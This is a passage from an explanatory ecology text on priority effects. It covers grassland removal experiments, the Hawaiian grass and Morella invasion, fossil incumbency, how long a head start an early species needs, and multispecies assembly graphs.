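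The team expected new species to move into the gaps and then keep their place there. Instead, the grasses and legumes came back within three years, largely as the same species as before. The team measured species replacement on a scale from 0 (none replaced) to 1 (all replaced). Between 2010 and 2013, grasses and their relatives scored 0.39 in plots where the team had killed them and 0.41 in untouched plots. Legumes scored 0.13 and 0.17. Neither difference was statistically significant.

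The removals did have small effects on other plants. Without grasses, slightly more species of large, competitive herbs and grasses appeared, as expected if similar plants had been preempting their resources. Without legumes, the plots had fewer of these species (an average of 10.6, compared with 11.8) and more species of young trees (1.6, compared with 1.2). Legumes compete weakly in these grasslands, so Helsen and colleagues attribute this to nitrogen that the legumes had added to the soil. They did not measure changes in soil nitrogen, so both mechanisms are inferred from which types of plant responded.

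The return of the removed species has been interpreted as a sign that the original priority effects had persisted, probably because the dead plants had left the soil in a condition that suited their own species. But the removals also gave every surviving species a head start over the removed ones, and it excluded almost none of them. On this reading, the result is evidence against strong priority effects in these grasslands.

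The team acknowledges that there are simpler explanations too. The team left the dead roots in the ground, and these may have kept affecting other plants. The same species grew all around each plot, and many of the grasses spread sideways by shoots, so they could return without growing from seed. To find out whether the soil was responsible, researchers would have to swap soil between plots, or sow the missing species and their competitors in equal numbers.

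### Invasive grasses in Hawai'i

Researchers returned to a site in Hawai'i Volcanoes National Park to check whether an established plant's changes to the soil had lasted. The native woodland there has scattered ʻōhiʻa trees above a dense layer of shrubs. Introduced grasses spread through it in the 1960s and 1970s and fuelled fires in 1970 and 1987. Molasses grass (*Melinis minutiflora*), an African species, then took over the burned ground and suppressed young native trees and shrubs.

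The native plants were there long before the grass. They lost the site because fire killed them, and the grass then became the resident species.

The invasive grass increased the supply of soil nitrogen only temporarily. In the 1990s, soil under the grass was releasing nitrogen in a form plants can use at two to four times the normal rate. This helped the grass, because a shortage of nitrogen limited its growth, and it seemed that this niche modification could keep the grass in place indefinitely. Yelenik and D'Antonio (2013), in *Self-reinforcing impacts of plant invasions change over time*, returned about 17 years later and found that the rate had fallen to its pre-invasion level.

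The decline seems real, and not a result of different weather in the two periods. *Long-term ecosystem impacts of invasions and implications for community dynamics* (Yelenik, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2012) reported that rates in the native woodland stayed constant over the same years. UC Santa Barbara's *Plant Invasions* adds that rainfall was similar in both periods and that laboratory tests at constant moisture gave the same pattern.

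Why the grass lost the advantage it had created is less certain. Yelenik and colleagues had predicted the loss because the grass takes up little nitrogen in winter, when heavy rain can wash nitrogen out of the soil. If they are right, the grass's own pattern of growth caused the loss. Their results fit the prediction, but do not show where the nitrogen went.

The grass also began to die back in places. The researchers planted seedlings of seven woody species to find out what might replace it. They added nitrogen to some, to imitate the early years of the invasion, and reduced competition from the grass around others, to imitate the later, patchier stage. Five of the seven species grew and survived better with either treatment, so the change from rich soil and dense grass to poorer soil and thinner grass made little overall difference to them.

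The other two species, both trees, did much better in the later conditions. Bacteria help them get nitrogen from the air, so poor soil was less of a problem for them. One was koa, a native that is rare in the area and spreads slowly. The other was *Morella faya* (formerly *Myrica faya*), the introduced tree that had already enriched forest soil elsewhere in Hawai'i. It grows fast, and birds carry its seeds.

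*Morella* is the one that moved in. D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack (2017), in *Ecosystem vs. community recovery 25 years after grass invasions and fire*, measured plant growth at burned and unburned sites about 25 years after the last fire:

| | Mid-1990s | 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| *Morella*'s share of growth above ground, burned sites | 0 percent | 63 percent |
| *Morella*'s share of growth above ground, unburned sites | 0 percent | 21 percent |
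| Total growth in burned sites compared with unburned | About 65 percent lower | No clear difference |

Total growth in the burned woodland had recovered, but native shrubs still produced about 20 times more growth in the unburned sites than in the burned ones. D'Antonio and colleagues found no sign that the original community was returning. They describe the burned ground as a savanna of molasses grass and *Morella*, and expect it to last for decades.

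The grass thus held back native plants for longer than it altered soil nitrogen. In the planting experiment, most seedlings grew better when the researchers reduced competition from the grass, which is good evidence that living grass still held back woody plants, probably by taking light, water or space. Researchers also measured the change in nitrogen directly. Both competition and the nitrogen change were at work in the 1990s, but how much each contributed to keeping native species out is still an inference.

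It is also unclear whether the native plants are being kept out or are just slow to return. Few seeds may be reaching the burned ground, and the trunks of ʻōhiʻa trees thicken by only about 1.5 percent a year, compared with 17.4 percent for *Morella* on burned ground. Twenty-five years is less than one generation for such a slow-growing tree. The community also changed from grassland to savanna without another fire, so by the strict standard it was never a stable state, although the change has made little difference to native shrubs.

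*Morella* reached about the same density in the native woodland as on the burned ground. Neither the native plants nor the grass kept it out, though each had been there for years before it arrived.

### Incumbents in the fossil record

Palaeobiologists study first arrivals that held their position for millions of years, mainly by looking at what happened when such groups disappeared. Birds and placental mammals, for example, diversified rapidly after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Mammals had already lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and the usual explanation is that the dinosaurs, as incumbents, had kept them out of many ecological roles.

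The same thing may happen within one group. Stroud and colleagues give the example of ammonoids, extinct animals with coiled shells, related to squid. After the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, the surviving ammonoids diversified into roles that other ammonoids had held.

These cases easily meet the requirement for turnover, but not the others. Climate, sea level and vegetation all change over millions of years, and the events that removed the incumbents also changed the environment for the survivors. Mammals may have diversified partly because new kinds of habitat and food appeared afterwards. The timing fits both release from incumbents and these other causes.

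It is also hard to show that the order of arrival mattered. If dinosaurs were better than mammals at being large animals, they would have filled those roles whichever group had evolved into them first, and their extinction would have removed the stronger competitor, not merely the earlier one. In a laboratory, a researcher could reverse the order and see whether the outcome changed, but the fossil record contains only one sequence.

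Even if order mattered, we could not identify the mechanism from fossils. Dinosaurs might have held mammals back by eating the same food, which would be preemption, by browsing and trampling the vegetation until it changed, which would be modification, or by eating the mammals. All three would leave a similar record of small mammals before the extinction and larger ones afterwards. Preemption is more plausible for the ammonoids, because members of one group are more likely to need the same things, but similar shells are not evidence that food or space was scarce.

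Models of evolution have shown that priority effects can influence which groups split into new species and which die out. This makes incumbency plausible but doesn't show that it happened in a particular case. Stroud and colleagues suggest combining the fossil evidence with experiments on fast-breeding organisms. A bacterium that divides every hour passes through 8,760 generations in a year, while a mammal that breeds once a year would need almost nine thousand years. Researchers could let one strain diversify first, remove it, and see whether a second strain then spreads into the roles it had filled. They could also reverse the order of the strains. However, bacteria in a flask live so differently from dinosaurs that the results would be weak evidence about why mammals stayed small.

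## How much of a head start does an early arrival need?

In his 2015 review, Fukami gave two conditions for priority effects. The first species must grow fast enough to fill the site, or change it, before others arrive. The species pool must also contain species that can exclude one another. If the same species wins from any starting point, a competitor that arrives first will still be displaced.

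It helps to measure a head start in doublings, because ten days is a long time for a bacterium but trivial for an oak. In the earlier Lotka-Volterra example with competition effects of 1.5 and 1.2, species 1 had to outnumber species 2 by more than 2.5 to 1 to win. Suppose both species arrive in equally small groups and grow at the same rate on empty ground. Species 1 reaches that ratio after log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, doublings. That takes about 80 minutes for a bacterium that doubles every hour and 16 months for a plant that doubles its numbers every year. Species 2 can arrive up to 1.3 doublings late and still win.

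If species 2 arrives with ten times as many founders as species 1 had, species 1 must already have grown 25-fold (4.6 doublings) to keep it out. Once species 1 has filled the site, a longer head start doesn't help. Species 2 can then displace it by arriving at just over 40 percent of its density, even if species 1 has been there for a century.

### Growth compared with immigration

In nature, competitors arrive at irregular times, so the first species may or may not have filled the site by then. Suppose a founding group needs 20 doublings to fill a site. If d is its doubling time and w is the average wait for a competitor that arrives at random, then:

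chance of filling the site first = e^(−20d/w)

| Doubling time | Average wait for a competitor | Time to fill the site | Chance of filling it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 week | 20 hours | 89 percent |
| 10 hours | 1 week | 200 hours | 30 percent |
| 10 hours | 10 weeks | 200 hours | 89 percent |
| 1 year | 168 years | 20 years | 89 percent |

The result depends only on the ratio of d to w, so a slow-growing species can have the same chance as a fast one if its competitors arrive rarely enough.

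According to *Phylogenetic relatedness and the strength of priority effects in nectar yeast communities*, flowers of the Californian shrub last seven or eight days, and yeast numbers in their nectar seem to level off when a flower is three or four days old. Pollinators bring most of the yeast. A second yeast that arrives on day two therefore finds the population still growing, but by day five the nectar probably holds as much yeast as it can support.

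Heavy immigration usually makes sites more alike, because the most common species in the region keeps arriving everywhere. Zou and Rudolf point out that this effect is weaker when arrival time changes how strongly individuals compete. Which species competes better at a site then depends on which arrived first rather than on which is more common.

### Three weeks in a pot

In the ragwort experiment, a gap of 21 days almost completely reversed the result. Delory and colleagues measured these shares at harvest:

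| When they sowed the ragwort | Ragwort's share of biomass above ground |
|---|---|
| 21 days before the natives | 96 percent |
| On the same day | 40 percent |
| 21 days after the natives | Less than 0.6 percent |

The researchers aimed for 25 ragwort plants and 150 native plants in each pot. Ragwort was therefore heavily outnumbered even where it took over, so its advantage must have come from the size of its plants.

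The shares overstate the effect of competition, because the plants sown first were also three weeks older. Even so, late ragwort weighed 96 to 99 percent less than ragwort of the same age sown at the same time as the natives. When the natives were sown second, the grasses weighed 77 to 93 percent less than their controls, and the legumes weighed 61 percent less.

Arriving first had smaller effects. Grasses sown before the ragwort weighed 62 to 66 percent more than grasses sown with it, and legumes weighed 44 percent more. Ragwort sown early weighed 64 percent more than ragwort sown with grasses, and 138 percent more than ragwort sown with a mixture of grasses and legumes.

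Delory and colleagues chose 21 days partly because von Gillhaussen and others had compared gaps of three and six weeks in grassland plants. In that experiment, the length of the gap mattered, but much less than which plants came first. This suggests that much of the effect had appeared by three weeks, though it leaves open whether one week would have been enough.

### Gaps of five to twenty days

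Kardol, Souza and Classen tested shorter gaps in a greenhouse experiment in Tennessee, reported in *Resource availability mediates the importance of priority effects in plant community assembly* (2013). They planted one seedling of each of 16 species in each of 50 small containers. The seedlings went in as four groups of four, always in the same order, with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 days between groups. Half the containers received four times as much fertiliser as the others.

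After 111 days, communities with longer gaps between plantings differed more from those planted all at once. Gap length accounted for 92 percent of the variation in this difference, and fertiliser for 3 percent.

Fertiliser mattered more for which species survived. In the fertilised containers, planting in stages reduced the number of species by up to about 40 percent, and at the longest gaps the last group planted produced almost nothing. With little fertiliser, nearly all the species established however long the gap was. Kardol and colleagues think that the early plants grew fast on rich soil and shaded the later ones, but they did not test this by varying light separately.

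Even the five-day gap changed how the fertilised communities developed, but not those in the poorer soil. But by harvest, the communities planted at five-day gaps did not differ significantly from those planted all at once. Five days seems to have been close to the shortest gap that made any difference in this experiment.

The experiment had no controls of the same age. With 20-day gaps, the last group went in on day 61 and grew for only 50 days, so some of the effect of longer gaps came from the late plants being younger. This doesn't affect the comparison between rich and poor soil, where the plants were the same age.

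An early start did not make up for slow growth. The third group ended up much heavier than the second, largely because it contained fast-growing common ragweed.

Sowing dates can also mislead about which plant has the head start. *Germination speed modulates priority effects*, a 2026 field study, distinguishes the arrival of seeds from the arrival of seedlings. If one species germinates in three days and another in ten, the faster one can arrive five days later and still come up two days earlier.

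### Bacteria that arrive hours or days apart

An early species may not have to fill a site before its competitor arrives. In *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota*, the researchers added the second set of strains on day three because the first set was still multiplying rapidly and had not filled the gut, but the first strains still dominated on day ten. A pilot experiment gave a different mix when all the strains arrived together, so the first strains did not dominate merely because they were better competitors. The main experiment used only the three-day delay, so it can't show how short a head start would have been enough.

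*Bioluminescence may be affected by strain assembly history in a marine symbiont* (2026) describes starting strains of a luminous bacterium only four hours apart. In other cultures, the researchers started the strains together but in unequal numbers. After up to 24 hours, the mix of strains closely reflected how each culture had started.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two strains that start at ten to one and grow equally fast will still be at ten to one when the food runs out, even if neither has any special effect on the other. For the first strain to exclude the second, its lead would have to keep widening, and a day may be too short to show that.

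### A threshold or a gradual effect?

Most experiments can't show how long a head start needs to be, because they test only one length. Of the 222 experiments in Zou and Rudolf's review that manipulated arrival time, only 58 used a range of delays. The rest compared treatments such as early, late and simultaneous arrival.

Suppose a latecomer grows to 10 grams when it starts with its competitor and 2 grams when it starts 20 days later. At least two patterns fit these results:

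| Delay | Latecomer's weight if the effect is gradual | Latecomer's weight if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 10 g | 10 g |
| 5 days | 8 g | 10 g |
| 10 days | 6 g | 2 g |
| 15 days | 4 g | 2 g |
| 20 days | 2 g | 2 g |

Someone who wants native plants to suppress an invader would need to sow them 20 days early in the first case but only 10 days early in the second. An experiment that tests only delays of 0 and 20 days would give the same two results in both cases.

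An early-versus-late comparison can also miss a priority effect. In the Lotka-Volterra example, a head start of one doubling gives species 1 a lead of only 2 to 1, which is too small, so species 2 wins in both orders. A researcher might conclude that order doesn't matter, but with a head start of two doublings, species 1 would lead 4 to 1 and keep the site.

Zou and Rudolf expect abrupt changes when a head start works through numbers, and usually gradual ones when it works through traits such as size. But a gradual change in competition can still abruptly change which species survive. Suppose the early species' effect on the latecomer is 0.9 when they start together and rises by 0.02 with each day of delay, while the latecomer's effect on the early species stays below 1. If each species' effect on itself is 1, the two coexist when the delay is less than five days, and the early species excludes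 the latecomer when it is longer, even though the latecomer's growth declines smoothly as the delay increases.

To find the pattern, Zou and Rudolf recommend testing a range of delays that covers at least one generation or life stage. With slow-growing species, researchers can sometimes avoid that wait by putting together individuals of different sizes or life stages, which imitates different arrival times.

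### Which species gain most from a head start?

The same head start has different effects on different pairs of species. *Historical contingency in species interactions* (Vannette and Fukami, 2014) predicts stronger priority effects when the two species use more of the same resources (overlap), when the early one changes its surroundings more (impact), and when the late one's growth depends more on those surroundings (requirement). For example, an early yeast that uses up most of the amino acids in nectar should do little harm to a latecomer that hardly needs them.

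An early species needs less of a head start if each individual does more harm to latecomers. If each does twice as much harm, half as many can keep a latecomer out, but this shortens the head start by only one doubling time while the population is still growing exponentially. A faster growth rate shortens every doubling, so it will often matter more.

Vannette and Fukami tested the predictions with pairs of nectar yeasts in four artificial nectars that differed in food supply and harshness. After five days, they measured the priority effects and how each yeast had changed the nectar. *Multiple niche components predict the strength of priority effects*, their 2013 conference summary, reports that overlap explained 23 percent of the variation in strength, impact 11 percent and requirement 6.7 percent. The difference between benign and harsh nectar explained another 5.8 percent. Even if these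 shares can be added, more than half the variation remains unexplained.

Dhami (2016) takes the link with amino acids as further evidence that a shortage of them causes the priority effects. In the later experiment by Grainger's team, however, adding amino acids reversed few of the effects, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. Yeasts that use similar amino acids may also be alike in other ways, and one of those could be the cause.

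Relatedness is easier to use as a guide, because ecologists can often look it up without growing the species. Among the nectar yeasts, priority effects were stronger between closer relatives. But according to Stanford University's *Niche-based predictions*, the three niche components together predicted the strength of these effects twice as well as relatedness did.

Relatedness also helped to predict responses in a much richer community. In *Experimental species introductions influence fungal community succession through positive and negative effects*, Saine, Fukami and colleagues (2025) introduced fungi into dead wood that other fungi already occupied, and found that related residents tended to respond in similar ways. This helps to identify which residents are sensitive to a newcomer, but provides little evidence about how long a resident needs to establish itself.

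### Productivity and the size of the site

Fukami's first condition implies that a shorter head start should be enough where species grow faster. The results from the fertilised containers in Tennessee fit this, as do those from the nectar yeasts, whose priority effects were stronger in benign than in harsh nectar. A harsh environment can also keep the second condition from being met, if so few species tolerate it that the same ones win every time.

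Other results go the opposite way. Nitrogen reduced the harm that native plants did to the late invader *Chromolaena*, and in Sarneel's riverside experiment priority effects were stronger on dry soil than on wet. Fertiliser can help the latecomer grow, but it can also help the resident shade the latecomer. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the plants are to covering the ground.

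Small sites should favour the first arrival, because it fills them sooner and fewer competitors land on them in the meantime. Suppose a plant doubles its numbers every year, each square metre has room for 1,000 plants, and one competing seed lands on each square metre per century. A single founder would fill one square metre in about 10 years, with a 90 percent chance that no competing seed lands there before then. It would need about 17 years to fill 100 square metres, and about 17 competing seeds would land there in that time. Some would probably land on ground the first species had not yet reached.

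That calculation assumes all the seeds come from far away. In the smallest clearings in Maine, where knotted wrack could spread in from the edge, small size instead helped the species already surrounding the site.

### The early-bird effect

A species can also win by growing fast whenever fresh food arrives, even if it uses food less efficiently than its competitors once food becomes scarce. Microbiologists call this the early-bird effect. It can occur where food comes in bursts and many cells die or wash away in between, or where researchers move a small part of a culture to fresh medium every day.

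Suppose a culture starts the day with a million cells of a fast species and a million of an efficient one. Food is plentiful for six hours. In that time the fast species doubles six times, to 64 million cells, and the efficient species five times, to 32 million. The remaining food supports another 60 million cells. Each efficient cell captures twice as much of this scarce food as a fast cell, but there are half as many efficient cells, so each species gains 30 million. The day ends with 94 million fast cells and 62 million efficient ones.

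If the researcher then transfers two million cells to fresh medium every day, the ratio of the fast species to its rival rises by about 50 percent daily. If food were plentiful for only one hour, the efficient species would win instead, leading by about 40 million cells to 24 million after the first day. When food is always scarce, as the R* rule assumes, the fast species never gets an early lead.

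In this example, the fast species wins even if it reaches the culture a month after its rival, because it gets a new lead with every fresh supply. The early-bird effect therefore favors the species that is early in each cycle, which need not be the one that arrived first. In this simple form, the effect also can't explain results like Ratzke and Gore's, in which either species won if it started out more common.

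### More than two species

Experiments on pairs of species may not predict what happens when many species arrive. Suppose that when only species A and B are present, whichever arrives first keeps the other out. If a third species suppresses A but not B, B may invade a site that A has held for years. The length of A's head start over B would then matter less than whether the third species had arrived.

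Song, Fukami and Saavedra (2021), in *Untangling the complexity of priority effects in multispecies communities*, counted the possible effects of arrival order by drawing communities as graphs. Each point is a combination of species, and each arrow shows what that combination becomes when a missing species invades. Two species have six possible graphs, three of which show priority effects. The first arrival may keep the site, the latecomer may always replace the resident, or one order may lead to coexistence and the other to a single species. The standard Lotka-Volterra model produces only the first, because it assumes that arrival order never changes the strength of competition.

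There are 41,979 possible graphs for three species. Song and colleagues estimate that for six species there are more possible graphs than atoms in the universe. These counts include every logically possible graph, and only experiments can show which ones occur in nature.

To measure how far someone could predict a community without knowing the order of arrival, they use:

predictability = 1 + Σ P(x) log P(x) / log(2^S − 1)

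Here S is the number of species, P(x) is the probability of ending up with combination x, and the sum runs over all combinations that can occur. A value of 1 means every order leads to the same community. If species A and B are equally likely to arrive in either order, and one order leads to B alone while the other leads to A and B together, predictability is 1 − log 2/log 3, or 0.37.

Predictability usually rises as each species gets more chances to invade, then levels off. Song and colleagues suggest that about ten chances are more than enough for communities of up to five species. Laboratory experiments that introduce each species only once may therefore make natural communities look less predictable than they are.

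Compositional cycles can be an exception. In one three-species example, where the community can leave a cycle for a stable state, repeated invasions raise predictability from 0.55 to 0.78. In a similar example where the community cannot leave the cycle, repeated invasions lower predictability from 0.32 to 0.18.

Song and colleagues found only two experiments with enough data to draw such graphs. James Drake's 1991 experiment with three algae had three stable states and a cycle that the community could leave. A 2003 experiment by Philip Warren and others on ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, had two stable states and no cycle. In both, predictability rose with repeated invasions and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

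The graphs show the order of arrival but not the delay. They work best if each community has nearly stopped changing before the next species arrives, but in the bee guts the second strains arrived while the first were still multiplying. If the outcome depends on how much the residents have grown by then, the same pair of species may need one arrow for a short delay and another for a long one.
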